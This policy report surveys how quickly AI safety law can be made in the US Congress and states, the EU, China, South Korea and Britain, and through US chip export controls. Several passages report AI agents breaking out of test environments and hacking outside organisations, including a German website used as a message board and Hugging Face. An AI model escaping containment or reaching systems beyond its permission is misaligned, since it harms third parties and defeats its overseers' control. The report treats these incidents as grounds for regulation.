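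Hashim and colleagues say the SAFE AI bill's biggest problem is the 18-month wait before most of its measures take effect, though the wait doesn't apply to emergency halt orders. Officials would need time to write safety standards and recruit evaluators able to work inside AI companies. If evaluations had to start after three months, the evaluators might have no standards to measure against.

The reason for the 18-month wait doesn't apply to every duty in the bill. California began requiring frameworks and incident reports three months after its law was signed, and the largest developers already comply. Congress could start those duties just as quickly and keep the wait for government testing. By the working deadline of the end of 2027, the country would have federal incident reports and a halt power, but not yet a full testing system.

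### Why Congress has not passed a bill

Many bills fail because leaders never schedule a vote. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. The Senate was in recess until September 14, while companies and reporters disclosed new incidents. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, describes one in which OpenAI's agents hacked a German website and used it as a message board.

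In the Senate, the chance of passing an AI safety bill before the midterm elections faded within three weeks. On September 10 Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected a bill as early as the following week. Six days later Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that the chance to act before the midterms had almost gone. By September 29 they reported, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the elections. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, had already cancelled a markup before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety.

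*White House opposition.* President Donald Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" in September and argued that the government already had great power over the companies. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports both men's statements, which gave Republican legislators little reason to work on a bill. A president can also veto a bill, and Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

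Senators can pass a bill without debate by unanimous consent, but one objection stops it. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried and failed to pass his AI Emergency Button Act, a "kill switch" bill, this way in mid-September, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried on September 29 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Cruz objected, according to Warner's office, as reported in Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026). The Senate did pass two of Warner's other bills, on health-care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency.

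An objection of this kind is little evidence of how many senators support a bill, because nobody counts votes. The leadership can still bring the bill to the floor in the ordinary way, but that takes days of Senate time and usually 60 votes to end debate. One senator's objection can therefore still stop a bill that the leaders don't consider a priority. For this reason, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed the leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), which would have the Energy Department test advanced AI. In mid-September the Senate had no date for that vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

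*Lobbying and election money.* Companies can influence a bill long before a vote, as Anthropic did with SB 1047 and by drafting its own federal bill. They and their investors also spend on elections. Leading the Future, a political group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, began in 2025 with more than $100 million. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safety rules.

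Both sides spent money, so it is hard to show that spending killed any particular bill. But the attack on Bores showed other legislators that sponsoring a frontier AI law could bring a well-funded opponent. Transformer, where Hashim and colleagues write, expects AI spending on the 2028 elections to far exceed that of the 2026 midterms.

### The dispute over preemption

Federal preemption of state AI laws has split both supporters and opponents of regulation. In 2025 Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to a budget bill. Senate rules limit such bills to budget matters, so the Commerce Committee rewrote the provision to make broadband funding depend on a state's compliance, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws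 in court, but an executive order can't repeal them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out that a consensus on requiring published safety frameworks has been emerging despite federal opposition.

Developers would rather follow one national law than several state ones. The state laws do duplicate some work, since the same incident can require a report within 15 days in California and another within 72 hours in New York. But the laws are similar enough that a company with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue can comply with all of them by following the strictest. The case for a national law that overrides state laws would be stronger if states had adopted safety standards that no single model could meet all at once.

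Advocates worry more about losing laws that already work. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good because it preempted so much state law. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called on Congress to fix the bill rather than abandon it. In September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to Senate leaders asking, at a minimum, for binding federal standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further (ARI, 2026).

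The July FRONTIER bill was meant to narrow the conflict. It would have stopped states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks, but exempted general laws, laws for children and rules about how people use AI. It would still have displaced most of what California, New York and Illinois had enacted. If preemption had begun at signing, developers could have gone a year without a legal duty to maintain a framework, because the federal requirement would have taken effect later.

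Congress could avoid that gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty takes effect. That would still not satisfy advocates who want states to be free to set stricter rules. The three December bills, which leave stronger state laws in place, have less Republican support than the July bill did. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, and Maloy is the only Republican backing any of the three.

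### What the midterms change

Democrats won control of Congress in November and take over in January 2027. They will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a vote, so Cruz will lose his power to schedule or cancel markups. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes light regulation, and also preemption if the federal standard is weak. A bill that overrides strong state laws is therefore less likely to pass than it was in July.

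Other obstacles remain after the election. Trump is president until January 2029, and a minority of senators can still block most bills. Democrats also have to agree among themselves, and before the election they had put forward many competing plans (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Some also feared that Republicans would pass their own bill in the weeks before January.

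Every pending bill expires when the new Congress begins on January 3, so sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills and restart the committee stage. They can reuse their drafts, which saves months. If a committee approved a bill by the summer and both chambers passed it by September 2027, early duties could begin by the end of that year, provided Congress allowed three months before they took effect, as California did. The SAFE AI measures that take effect after 18 months would begin in March 2029.

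A halt power has the best prospects. Kennedy is a Republican, and so is Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee in the outgoing Congress. Guthrie said in October that he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Legislators could also attach a short emergency provision to a bill that the president wants, such as the annual defence bill. The provision would then not need a separate floor debate, but the defence bill often doesn't pass until December.

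### Laws that passed in weeks

Congress can move much faster after a disaster. The table gives the time from the event to the president's signature.

| Law | Event | Signed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA PATRIOT Act (surveillance powers) | Attacks of September 11, 2001 | October 26, 2001 | 45 days |
| Emergency Economic Stabilization Act (bank rescue) | Collapse of Lehman Brothers, September 15, 2008 | October 3, 2008 | 18 days |
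| CARES Act (pandemic relief) | National emergency, March 13, 2020 | March 27, 2020 | 14 days |

In each case the president wanted the law and leaders of both parties helped to pass it. Voters could already see the damage. Officials also had a text or a plan ready early. The Justice Department sent Congress a draft within about a week of the 2001 attacks that included measures it had wanted for some time. The laws also relied mainly on existing institutions, so the FBI could use new surveillance powers and the Treasury could send money without waiting for a new agency. Even so, the House rejected the first version of the bank rescue and passed a revised one only after share prices fell sharply.

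When a law does require a new organisation, it takes longer to implement after it is signed. Congress created the Transportation Security Administration 69 days after the 2001 attacks and gave it a year to put federal screeners in US airports. The agency met the deadline by hiring more than 40,000 people. The whole process, from the attacks to having screeners at work, took about 14 months with almost unlimited political support. An AI testing body would need far fewer people, but they would be harder to find.

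The AI incidents of 2026 did not create the same conditions. OpenAI's models broke into or probed outside systems, including US government websites, but caused no damage that most people could see. In response, Trump dismissed the danger and then, on September 29, signed a voluntary accord with AI companies. Further near misses may not produce a law unless the president changes his mind.

A legislature that waits for a disaster gives up on preventing the first one. It can still prepare for a second by finishing the text of a halt power and emergency reporting rules beforehand, so that leaders don't have to vote on a hurried draft. Emergency laws also tend to outlast the emergency. Congress set many of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, then made most of them permanent. Legislators must vote again to keep a law that has an expiry date, but they may not look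 closely at how it has worked.

### Why a compute threshold can miss the most capable models

A law that passes in time must also cover the dangerous models to be effective. California's SB 53 and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, both set a threshold of 10^26 operations and count computation in almost the same way. Developers add up the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major modification. New York's amended law follows California's approach.

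Counting all training stages together prevents a company from avoiding the law by splitting computation between them. Suppose a company trains a base model with 7 × 10^25 operations and then uses 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The law applies because the total is 1.1 × 10^26, although neither stage would pass the threshold alone.

But the count starts again with each new base model. If better methods let the company train a successor with 5 × 10^25 operations and refine it with another 3 × 10^25, the total is only 8 × 10^25, so the successor falls outside the law even if it is more capable than the first model.

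This seems to have happened already. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Regulators who relied on those estimates could therefore have believed that the law covered models it did not.

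Anthropic probably remains covered, because a company needs to train only one model above the threshold to count as a frontier developer. But many of the duties apply model by model. In the July FRONTIER bill, the safety framework, incident reports and emergency orders concern only frontier models. If a leading model were trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold, its developer would not have to report the theft of its weights as a critical safety incident, and the Commerce Secretary could not use the bill's halt power against the model if it became dangerous.

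FRONTIER's revenue and spending tests don't close this gap, because they can add duties only for a company that has trained a model above the compute threshold.

Some drafters anticipated part of the problem. SB 1047 would have let a California agency change the compute threshold from 2027 onward. The version of the RAISE Act that passed in June 2025 also covered some smaller models made by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. SB 53 requires a state department to advise the legislature every year, starting in January 2027, on whether to change the law's definitions, but legislators would have to pass another bill to act on the advice.

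The July FRONTIER bill would let the new regulator raise the threshold but not lower it. This addresses the complaint, made by Dickinson and Frazier among others, that ordinary progress will bring too many harmless models under the law. But the bill does nothing about capable models that need less computation, which is the problem Kaplan's figures point to.

A better rule would cover any developer that meets either the compute test or the spending test, and apply its duties to that developer's most capable models, however it trained them. This would still miss a small company that reached the frontier cheaply, so the regulator would also need authority to add a model after testing it. The smallest fix would be to let the regulator lower the threshold as well as raise it. Under the July text, though, no change could take effect until at least 180 days after publication. If METR's latest doubling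 time held, the length of tasks that models can finish would more than triple in that time.

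## Making AI law in the European Union, China and other countries

The European Union had binding rules for frontier models before any US state did. Its AI Act has applied to developers of these models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has also had the power to take a dangerous model off the European market. That power took effect more than five years after the Act was first proposed. China put rules on generative AI into force in about four months, but they address different risks.

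### Five years from proposal to enforcement

The European Commission proposes EU laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments, then have to agree on a common text. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI by its use. Software that ranks job applicants would count as "high-risk" and face strict rules, while a spam filter would face almost none. A general-purpose model did not fit this scheme because it has no single use.

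The Council added general-purpose AI to its version of the AI Act in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release. In June 2023 Parliament added duties for the companies that build the underlying models. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those duties with codes of conduct, partly to protect young European developers such as Mistral AI. In December negotiators agreed to keep a short list of duties in the law and leave the details to a code of practice.

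| Stage | Date | Months since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | April 2021 | |
| Council adds general-purpose AI | December 2022 | 20 |
| Parliament adds duties for model developers | June 2023 | 6 |
| Political agreement | December 2023 | 6 |
| Entry into force | August 2024 | 8 |
| Duties for general-purpose models begin | August 2025 | 12 |
| Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 12 |

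The EU AI Act's frontier rules took less time than the Act as a whole because Parliament could add them to a bill that was already halfway through the legislative process. The first duties applied 26 months after Parliament's text, not much longer than the 22 months for New York's RAISE Act. Enforcement took another year to begin.

Since August 2025, every provider of a new general-purpose model has had to document it and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones, must also test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the weights and report serious incidents. They must notify the Commission as soon as they know they are developing such a model, so officials learn about it before it is released. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but developers replace their leading models so often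 that this extra time matters less each month.

For the first year, nobody could enforce these duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes that year as time for providers to work with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. The Commission reports in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that the office spent the year collecting information and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with providers.

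Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, test a model itself, require a provider to reduce a risk, and fine the provider up to 3% of its yearly turnover. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn or recalled, but only in the European market. A developer that withdrew a model from Europe could still use it in its own laboratories in California.

The EU completed some of the preparations for enforcing its AI Act only around the time the enforcement powers took effect. The Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts on June 1, according to its press release *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The procedural rules for testing models and imposing fines took effect on August 10, eight days after the powers to do so, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The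 AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler contrasts them with the "very cooperative" supervision of the year before.

### The first hard case

That summer, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked outside organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. In October the AI Office questioned both companies. The Commission later asked them to add the number of incidents, where these had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security and risk assessment, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

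On December 4 Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If proceedings open then, the formal case will have begun five or six months after the incident became publicly known, under a law that was already in force.

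The case may depend on whether the Act covers what happened. The Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers think this exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. The Commission could respond that the breaches show the companies failed to assess risks, as they must for models they sell in Europe. If the lawyers' reading prevails, it would leave a serious gap, because the Commission would learn that a model exists but could do little about it until its release.

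### A slow statute and a faster code

EU lawmakers knew that a statute could not keep up with the technology, so they put only broad duties in the AI Act, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks. Harmonised standards and, for general-purpose models, a code of practice explain how to meet those duties. Officials and experts can revise these documents without a new vote in Parliament. Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

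The compute threshold is also easy to change. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in California's law. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations is below the American thresholds but above the European one. The Commission can move the threshold through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. It can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if the model is capable enough, a power that the American laws don't provide.

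The code was late but usable. Independent experts led the work, which began in September 2024 and was due by May 2, 2025. They finished on July 10, only 23 days before the duties began. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission accepted that signatories would need longer for some measures, including cybersecurity.

The code's safety chapter is much more specific than the statute. A signatory must write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each covered model by the time the model reaches the market. The signatory must also bring in outside evaluators, unless it can show that the model is similar to one already known to be safe or that it could not find qualified evaluators.

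The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard, on quality management, which appeared that month, 41 months after the request. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models.

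Part of the difference comes from who decides the wording. The code's chairs consulted nearly a thousand participants but settled the text themselves, whereas a standards body has to find consensus among national delegations. The code's task was also easier because it had to suit a few dozen model developers, while the standards have to work for products as different as toys, medical devices and recruitment software.

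So the lower level delivered for frontier models at least once, but it is harder to tell whether it can keep up. The AI Office is meant to review the code at least every two years. At METR's latest doubling time, the length of tasks that models can finish would grow about a hundredfold in two years.

### What signing the code changes

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

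Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta still had not signed when enforcement began. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers of open-weight models, are not listed as signatories either.

A company that refuses to sign the code of practice must still meet every duty in the Act, but it has to prove compliance by its own method. Signatories can point to the code instead, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected them to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) says non-signatories give up the benefit of legal certainty.

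Europe's frontier rules rest on the code, which is quicker to produce than a harmonised standard but gives companies less legal certainty. If a company follows a harmonised standard, the law presumes that it complies, and the regulator has to show otherwise. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that the code carries no such presumption. It also removed the Commission's power to approve the code through a binding legal act.

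The code also depends heavily on companies' own reports. In November 2026 The Future Society and other groups told EU leaders in a letter that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asked for the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results. According to Uuk's summary of the letter, the groups also want the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market.

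### The digital omnibus

Without standards, companies could not be sure how to comply with the high-risk rules, which were to apply from August 2, 2026. Many member states had also not set up their national authorities. On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the rules as part of a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. Negotiators reached a deal on May 7, 2026. Parliament approved it on June 16 and the Council on June 29 (Shumaker, *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The amendments entered into force on July 27, six days before the original deadline.

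| Rule | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |
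| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's enforcement powers over those models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |

The omnibus gave the AI Office sole supervision of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so one regulator now usually oversees both a chatbot and the model behind it. For this reason, the law firm Cooley counts the office among the winners from the omnibus.

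Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks that Brussels only gained time. She considers the Act's requirements for high-risk systems too demanding, and postponing them does not change that. For planners, the omnibus is also a warning that a statutory deadline holds only if preparations keep up. When they fell behind, the legislators moved the date. They did so in eight months, so the EU can legislate quickly when a deadline is close and the change mostly relieves companies of work.

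The frontier rules were not delayed. Their code was finished and they had a single enforcer in Brussels, so there was no need to wait for standards or for 27 governments to appoint authorities.

### China's rules on generative AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, published draft rules on generative AI on April 11, 2023. It took comments for a month. On July 13, it and six other agencies issued the final Interim Measures, which took effect on August 15.

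China could move this quickly because no legislature had to vote. The agencies issued the measures as administrative rules under existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. In US terms, this was closer to executive power than to legislation. The regulator also had experience from its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, and on synthetic media, in force since January 2023. Under those rules, companies were already filing details of their algorithms in a registry. The leadership had a strong reason to act before chatbots that could discuss politics reached the public.

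The month of comments led to significant changes. The draft would have required providers to guarantee that training data were truthful, and to retrain a model within three months if it produced banned content. The final text calls for "effective measures" to improve accuracy and drops the three-month rule. It also exempts research and any service that a company does not offer to the Chinese public.

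In China, providers whose AI services can shape public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before they launch. This is in effect pre-release review, and it has kept services from the public until they were approved. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie to the general public on August 31, 2023, once it had approval. By the end of 2024, the regulator had registered 302 generative AI services.

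Officials mostly review content. The measures forbid output that undermines state power or "core socialist values", and they cover discrimination, false information, privacy, intellectual property and the protection of minors. They do not require tests of whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, and they do not address the theft of model weights or loss of control. They also exempt internal use, so they do not cover the stage at which a dangerous capability first appears.

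Chinese institutions have since addressed those risks, mainly through guidance. A technical document of February 2024 set out how providers should run the security assessment, including a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and briefly mentioned the risk of models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make weapons. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments. The second version of a national AI safety governance framework, from September 2025, discusses loss of control and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in some detail, but it is not binding.

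China's binding law has changed less. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, commits the state to monitoring AI risks and strengthening safety supervision, but sets no specific duties for frontier developers. The State Council, China's cabinet, included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025. The regulator could probably add tests for frontier models to its existing registration system within months, but it would need evaluators who can assess dangerous capabilities as well as forbidden speech.

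### South Korea and Britain

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Framework Act on December 26, 2024, merging 19 bills, and the law took effect on January 22, 2026. Much of it promotes the domestic industry. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and maintain a system for handling safety incidents. A government decree sets the compute threshold for these duties at 10^26 operations, so ministers can change it without a new law. For now, the threshold has the same weakness as the American ones. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so real enforcement will begin in 2027 at the earliest.

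Britain promised an AI law but repeatedly postponed it. The King's Speech of July 17, 2024, which set out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, included "appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. Ministers first spoke of acting within months, but in mid-2025 they put the bill off to a later session, partly so that it could also cover copyright. By the end of that year they had published no text. In the meantime Britain has relied on its AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, which tests frontier models before release with the companies' consent.

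### What speed cost, and what a slow law changed early

The main drawback of China's four-month process was that the rules were imprecise. Companies had to work out what "effective measures" meant from their dealings with the regulator until the technical document appeared, half a year after the rules took effect. Legal certainty suffered too, because launching a service depends on officials' approval and a company has little chance of challenging them in court. Consultation suffered less than one might expect, judging by how much the draft changed in a month, although the public could not see how the agencies weighed the comments.

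The EU consulted for years, but its AI Act still leaves uncertainty. Companies that prepared for the high-risk rules learned less than a week before the original start date that the new dates had become law, and the scope of the research exemption is still unclear. Some of the delay was useful, because without it the Act would have had no rules for general-purpose models. South Korea passed its law sooner by leaving hard questions to a decree, so companies had little time to prepare for the final details. Britain has avoided writing a bad law, but developers there can still refuse to let testers examine their models.

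There is fair evidence that the European law influenced companies before anyone could enforce it. Most leading Western developers signed the code a year before the Commission's enforcement powers began. They then gave the AI Office information and discussed their risk assessments with it. xAI published a finished safety framework in August 2025, the month the duties began.

The EU was only partly responsible for this. Several developers had safety frameworks before the Act entered into force, and xAI had promised one at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The EU's contribution is clearest in things companies had no other reason to do, such as sending a regulator in Brussels a report on every major model.

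OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code about a year before their agents escaped. They volunteered documents about the incidents, but Constantin reports that the AI Office found the documents insufficient. The office then sent formal requests, which it could not have done before August 2026.

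## Restricting exports of AI chips

Most of the laws described so far took at least a year to bind anyone, but the US government can restrict exports of AI chips within days because Congress gave it that power in 2018. BIS has used the power to limit China's supply of AI chips since 2022, and has loosened its rules as quickly as it tightened them.

### How an export control works

The Export Control Reform Act, signed in August 2018, lets the US government regulate exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The Act also covers later shipments of these items between foreign countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

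BIS first describes an item on the Commerce Control List. For AI chips, the main measure is total processing performance, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, scores about 36,000.

The exporter then checks whether that item needs a licence for its destination. If so, BIS reviews the application together with the Defense, State and Energy departments. The outcome often depends on the review policy. Officials nearly always refuse under a "presumption of denial", but may approve or refuse under case-by-case review. BIS can therefore allow or block exports by changing the review policy, without changing which chips are on the list.

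Other rules depend on who the buyer is. The Entity List names foreign organisations that cannot receive even ordinary American goods without a licence. BIS added the Chinese technology company Huawei in May 2019. A listed company can try to buy through a subsidiary, so in September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Six weeks later it suspended the change for a year as part of a trade truce with China.

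Most of Nvidia's chips come from factories in Taiwan, so a rule limited to goods leaving the United States would miss many of them. The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to goods that foreign factories make with certain American technology, software or equipment. It also stops Chinese companies from having the same Taiwanese factories make powerful AI chips that they designed themselves. BIS used the rule against Huawei in 2020 and applied it to advanced chips for China in 2022.

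BIS can also notify a single company by letter that a particular product now needs a licence. The letter binds the company on receipt. Nvidia received one about its A100 and H100 chips on August 26, 2022, six weeks before BIS published a rule for the whole industry.

### Why BIS can act without consultation

A US agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, consider public comments and then wait at least 30 days before the final version takes effect. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from all three steps. It also exempts BIS from the usual court review of agency decisions, so a company has few ways to challenge a rule.

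The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on this exemption for its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect the day it was published, January 15. In November, BIS filed a much more complicated rule on a Monday and put it into force that Thursday. The public could comment afterwards, until January 19, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

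The White House doesn't have to wait for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to write a rule. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

Officials still need time to decide on a policy and draft the rule. The January rule came 38 days after President Trump announced the policy, and BIS took a year to close the biggest gap in its first chip rule. An export control can take effect in days once it is written, but the whole process usually takes weeks or months.

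### The main rules and reversals

| Date | Change | Direction | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 7, 2022 | Licences for the most powerful AI chips and for chipmaking equipment | Tighter | Within two weeks |
| October 17, 2023 | New performance measure covers chips designed to avoid the first rule | Tighter | About a month later |
| December 2, 2024 | Limits on high-speed memory and more equipment; 140 additions to the Entity List | Tighter | Mostly the same day |
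| January 13, 2025 | AI diffusion rule sets worldwide limits | Tighter | Due in May 2025, never enforced |
| April 9, 2025 | Letter requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 | Tighter | Same day |
| May 13, 2025 | BIS says it will not enforce the diffusion rule | Looser | Same day |
| July 2025 | Government promises licences for the H20 | Looser | First licences in August |
| January 15, 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Looser | Same day |
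| November 19, 2026 | Licences for remote access and for five more countries | Tighter | Same day |

The 2022 rule applied only to chips that were both powerful and quick to exchange data with other chips. Nvidia reduced the connection speed and sold the resulting chip to China as the H800. In 2023 BIS dropped the connection-speed test, which brought the H800 under the controls. Nvidia responded with the H20, which had much less computing power, but its high memory bandwidth (the speed at which a chip reads data from memory) made it useful for running trained models.

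In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20 too, then reversed the decision three months later. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* links both moves to the tariff dispute with China. A trade negotiation can therefore remove a safeguard that depends on such a control, even when the danger from AI has not changed.

Trump went further on December 8, 2025, when he announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, in return for a 25% fee. BIS then switched to case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is within both limits, but Blackwell chips exceed them. An exporter must also show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, that shipments to China will not exceed half of those to US customers, and that an independent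 American laboratory has tested the chips. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, argued in an agency statement that sales under these conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

The fee may be illegal, because the Export Control Reform Act forbids charges connected with a licence and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The administration collects the money as an import tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan for testing. But as the Congressional Research Service points out, the chip companies have little reason to sue, because they could lose their licences if they won. So courts are unlikely to restrain a president who loosens the controls.

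The diffusion rule shows how a change of government can undo a more ambitious plan. The Biden administration issued the rule a week before leaving office. It would have exempted close allies, capped chip exports to most other countries and controlled the weights of some advanced models. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of it, but two days earlier BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally withdrew most of it only in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, companies could not be sure which parts still applied in the 18 months between.

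The administration sometimes tightened one part of the export control system while loosening another. In January 2026, as H200 sales to China became possible, Congress was considering limits on Chinese access to the same kind of chips over the internet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says the two moves sent mixed signals.

### The remote-access gap

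A Chinese developer can use chips it doesn't own by renting a data centre in Malaysia and sending its work there over the internet. For four years the rules restricted shipping chips to China but left most of this rental legal. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on December 3, 2026, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

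The November 2026 rule requires a licence if an exporter knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 760 H100s, to companies with headquarters in China. At 40% of peak speed, these chips would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the compute threshold in California's law, so the limit is low enough to prevent a Chinese company from training a very large model at one unlicensed site. Data centres that share work count as one, so a provider cannot avoid the limit just by splitting a cluster between two linked buildings.

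The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except in sales to qualifying American companies. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they comply, the remote-access gap will have closed about 52 months after the first chip rule, although BIS had the legal power to act throughout that time.

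### The chip measures in the defence bill

Congress is now trying to make some of the limits harder to reverse. Lawmakers put three chip measures into the annual defence bill in July 2026, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Scott gave the last necessary approval on December 3, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), and a senior House Republican published the full text on December 8.

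Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) describe the three measures in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. One would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told them that the bill would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access. Another measure would make businesses track their chips to combat smuggling. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March version of that bill gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose this duty. The last measure, the MATCH Act, would push allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment.

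If Trump signs the bill by the end of December, the Blackwell ban will last until about the end of June 2028, six months after the working deadline for the most urgent safeguards. A later administration could not lift it by issuing a new rule. But BIS could still approve H200 sales case by case.

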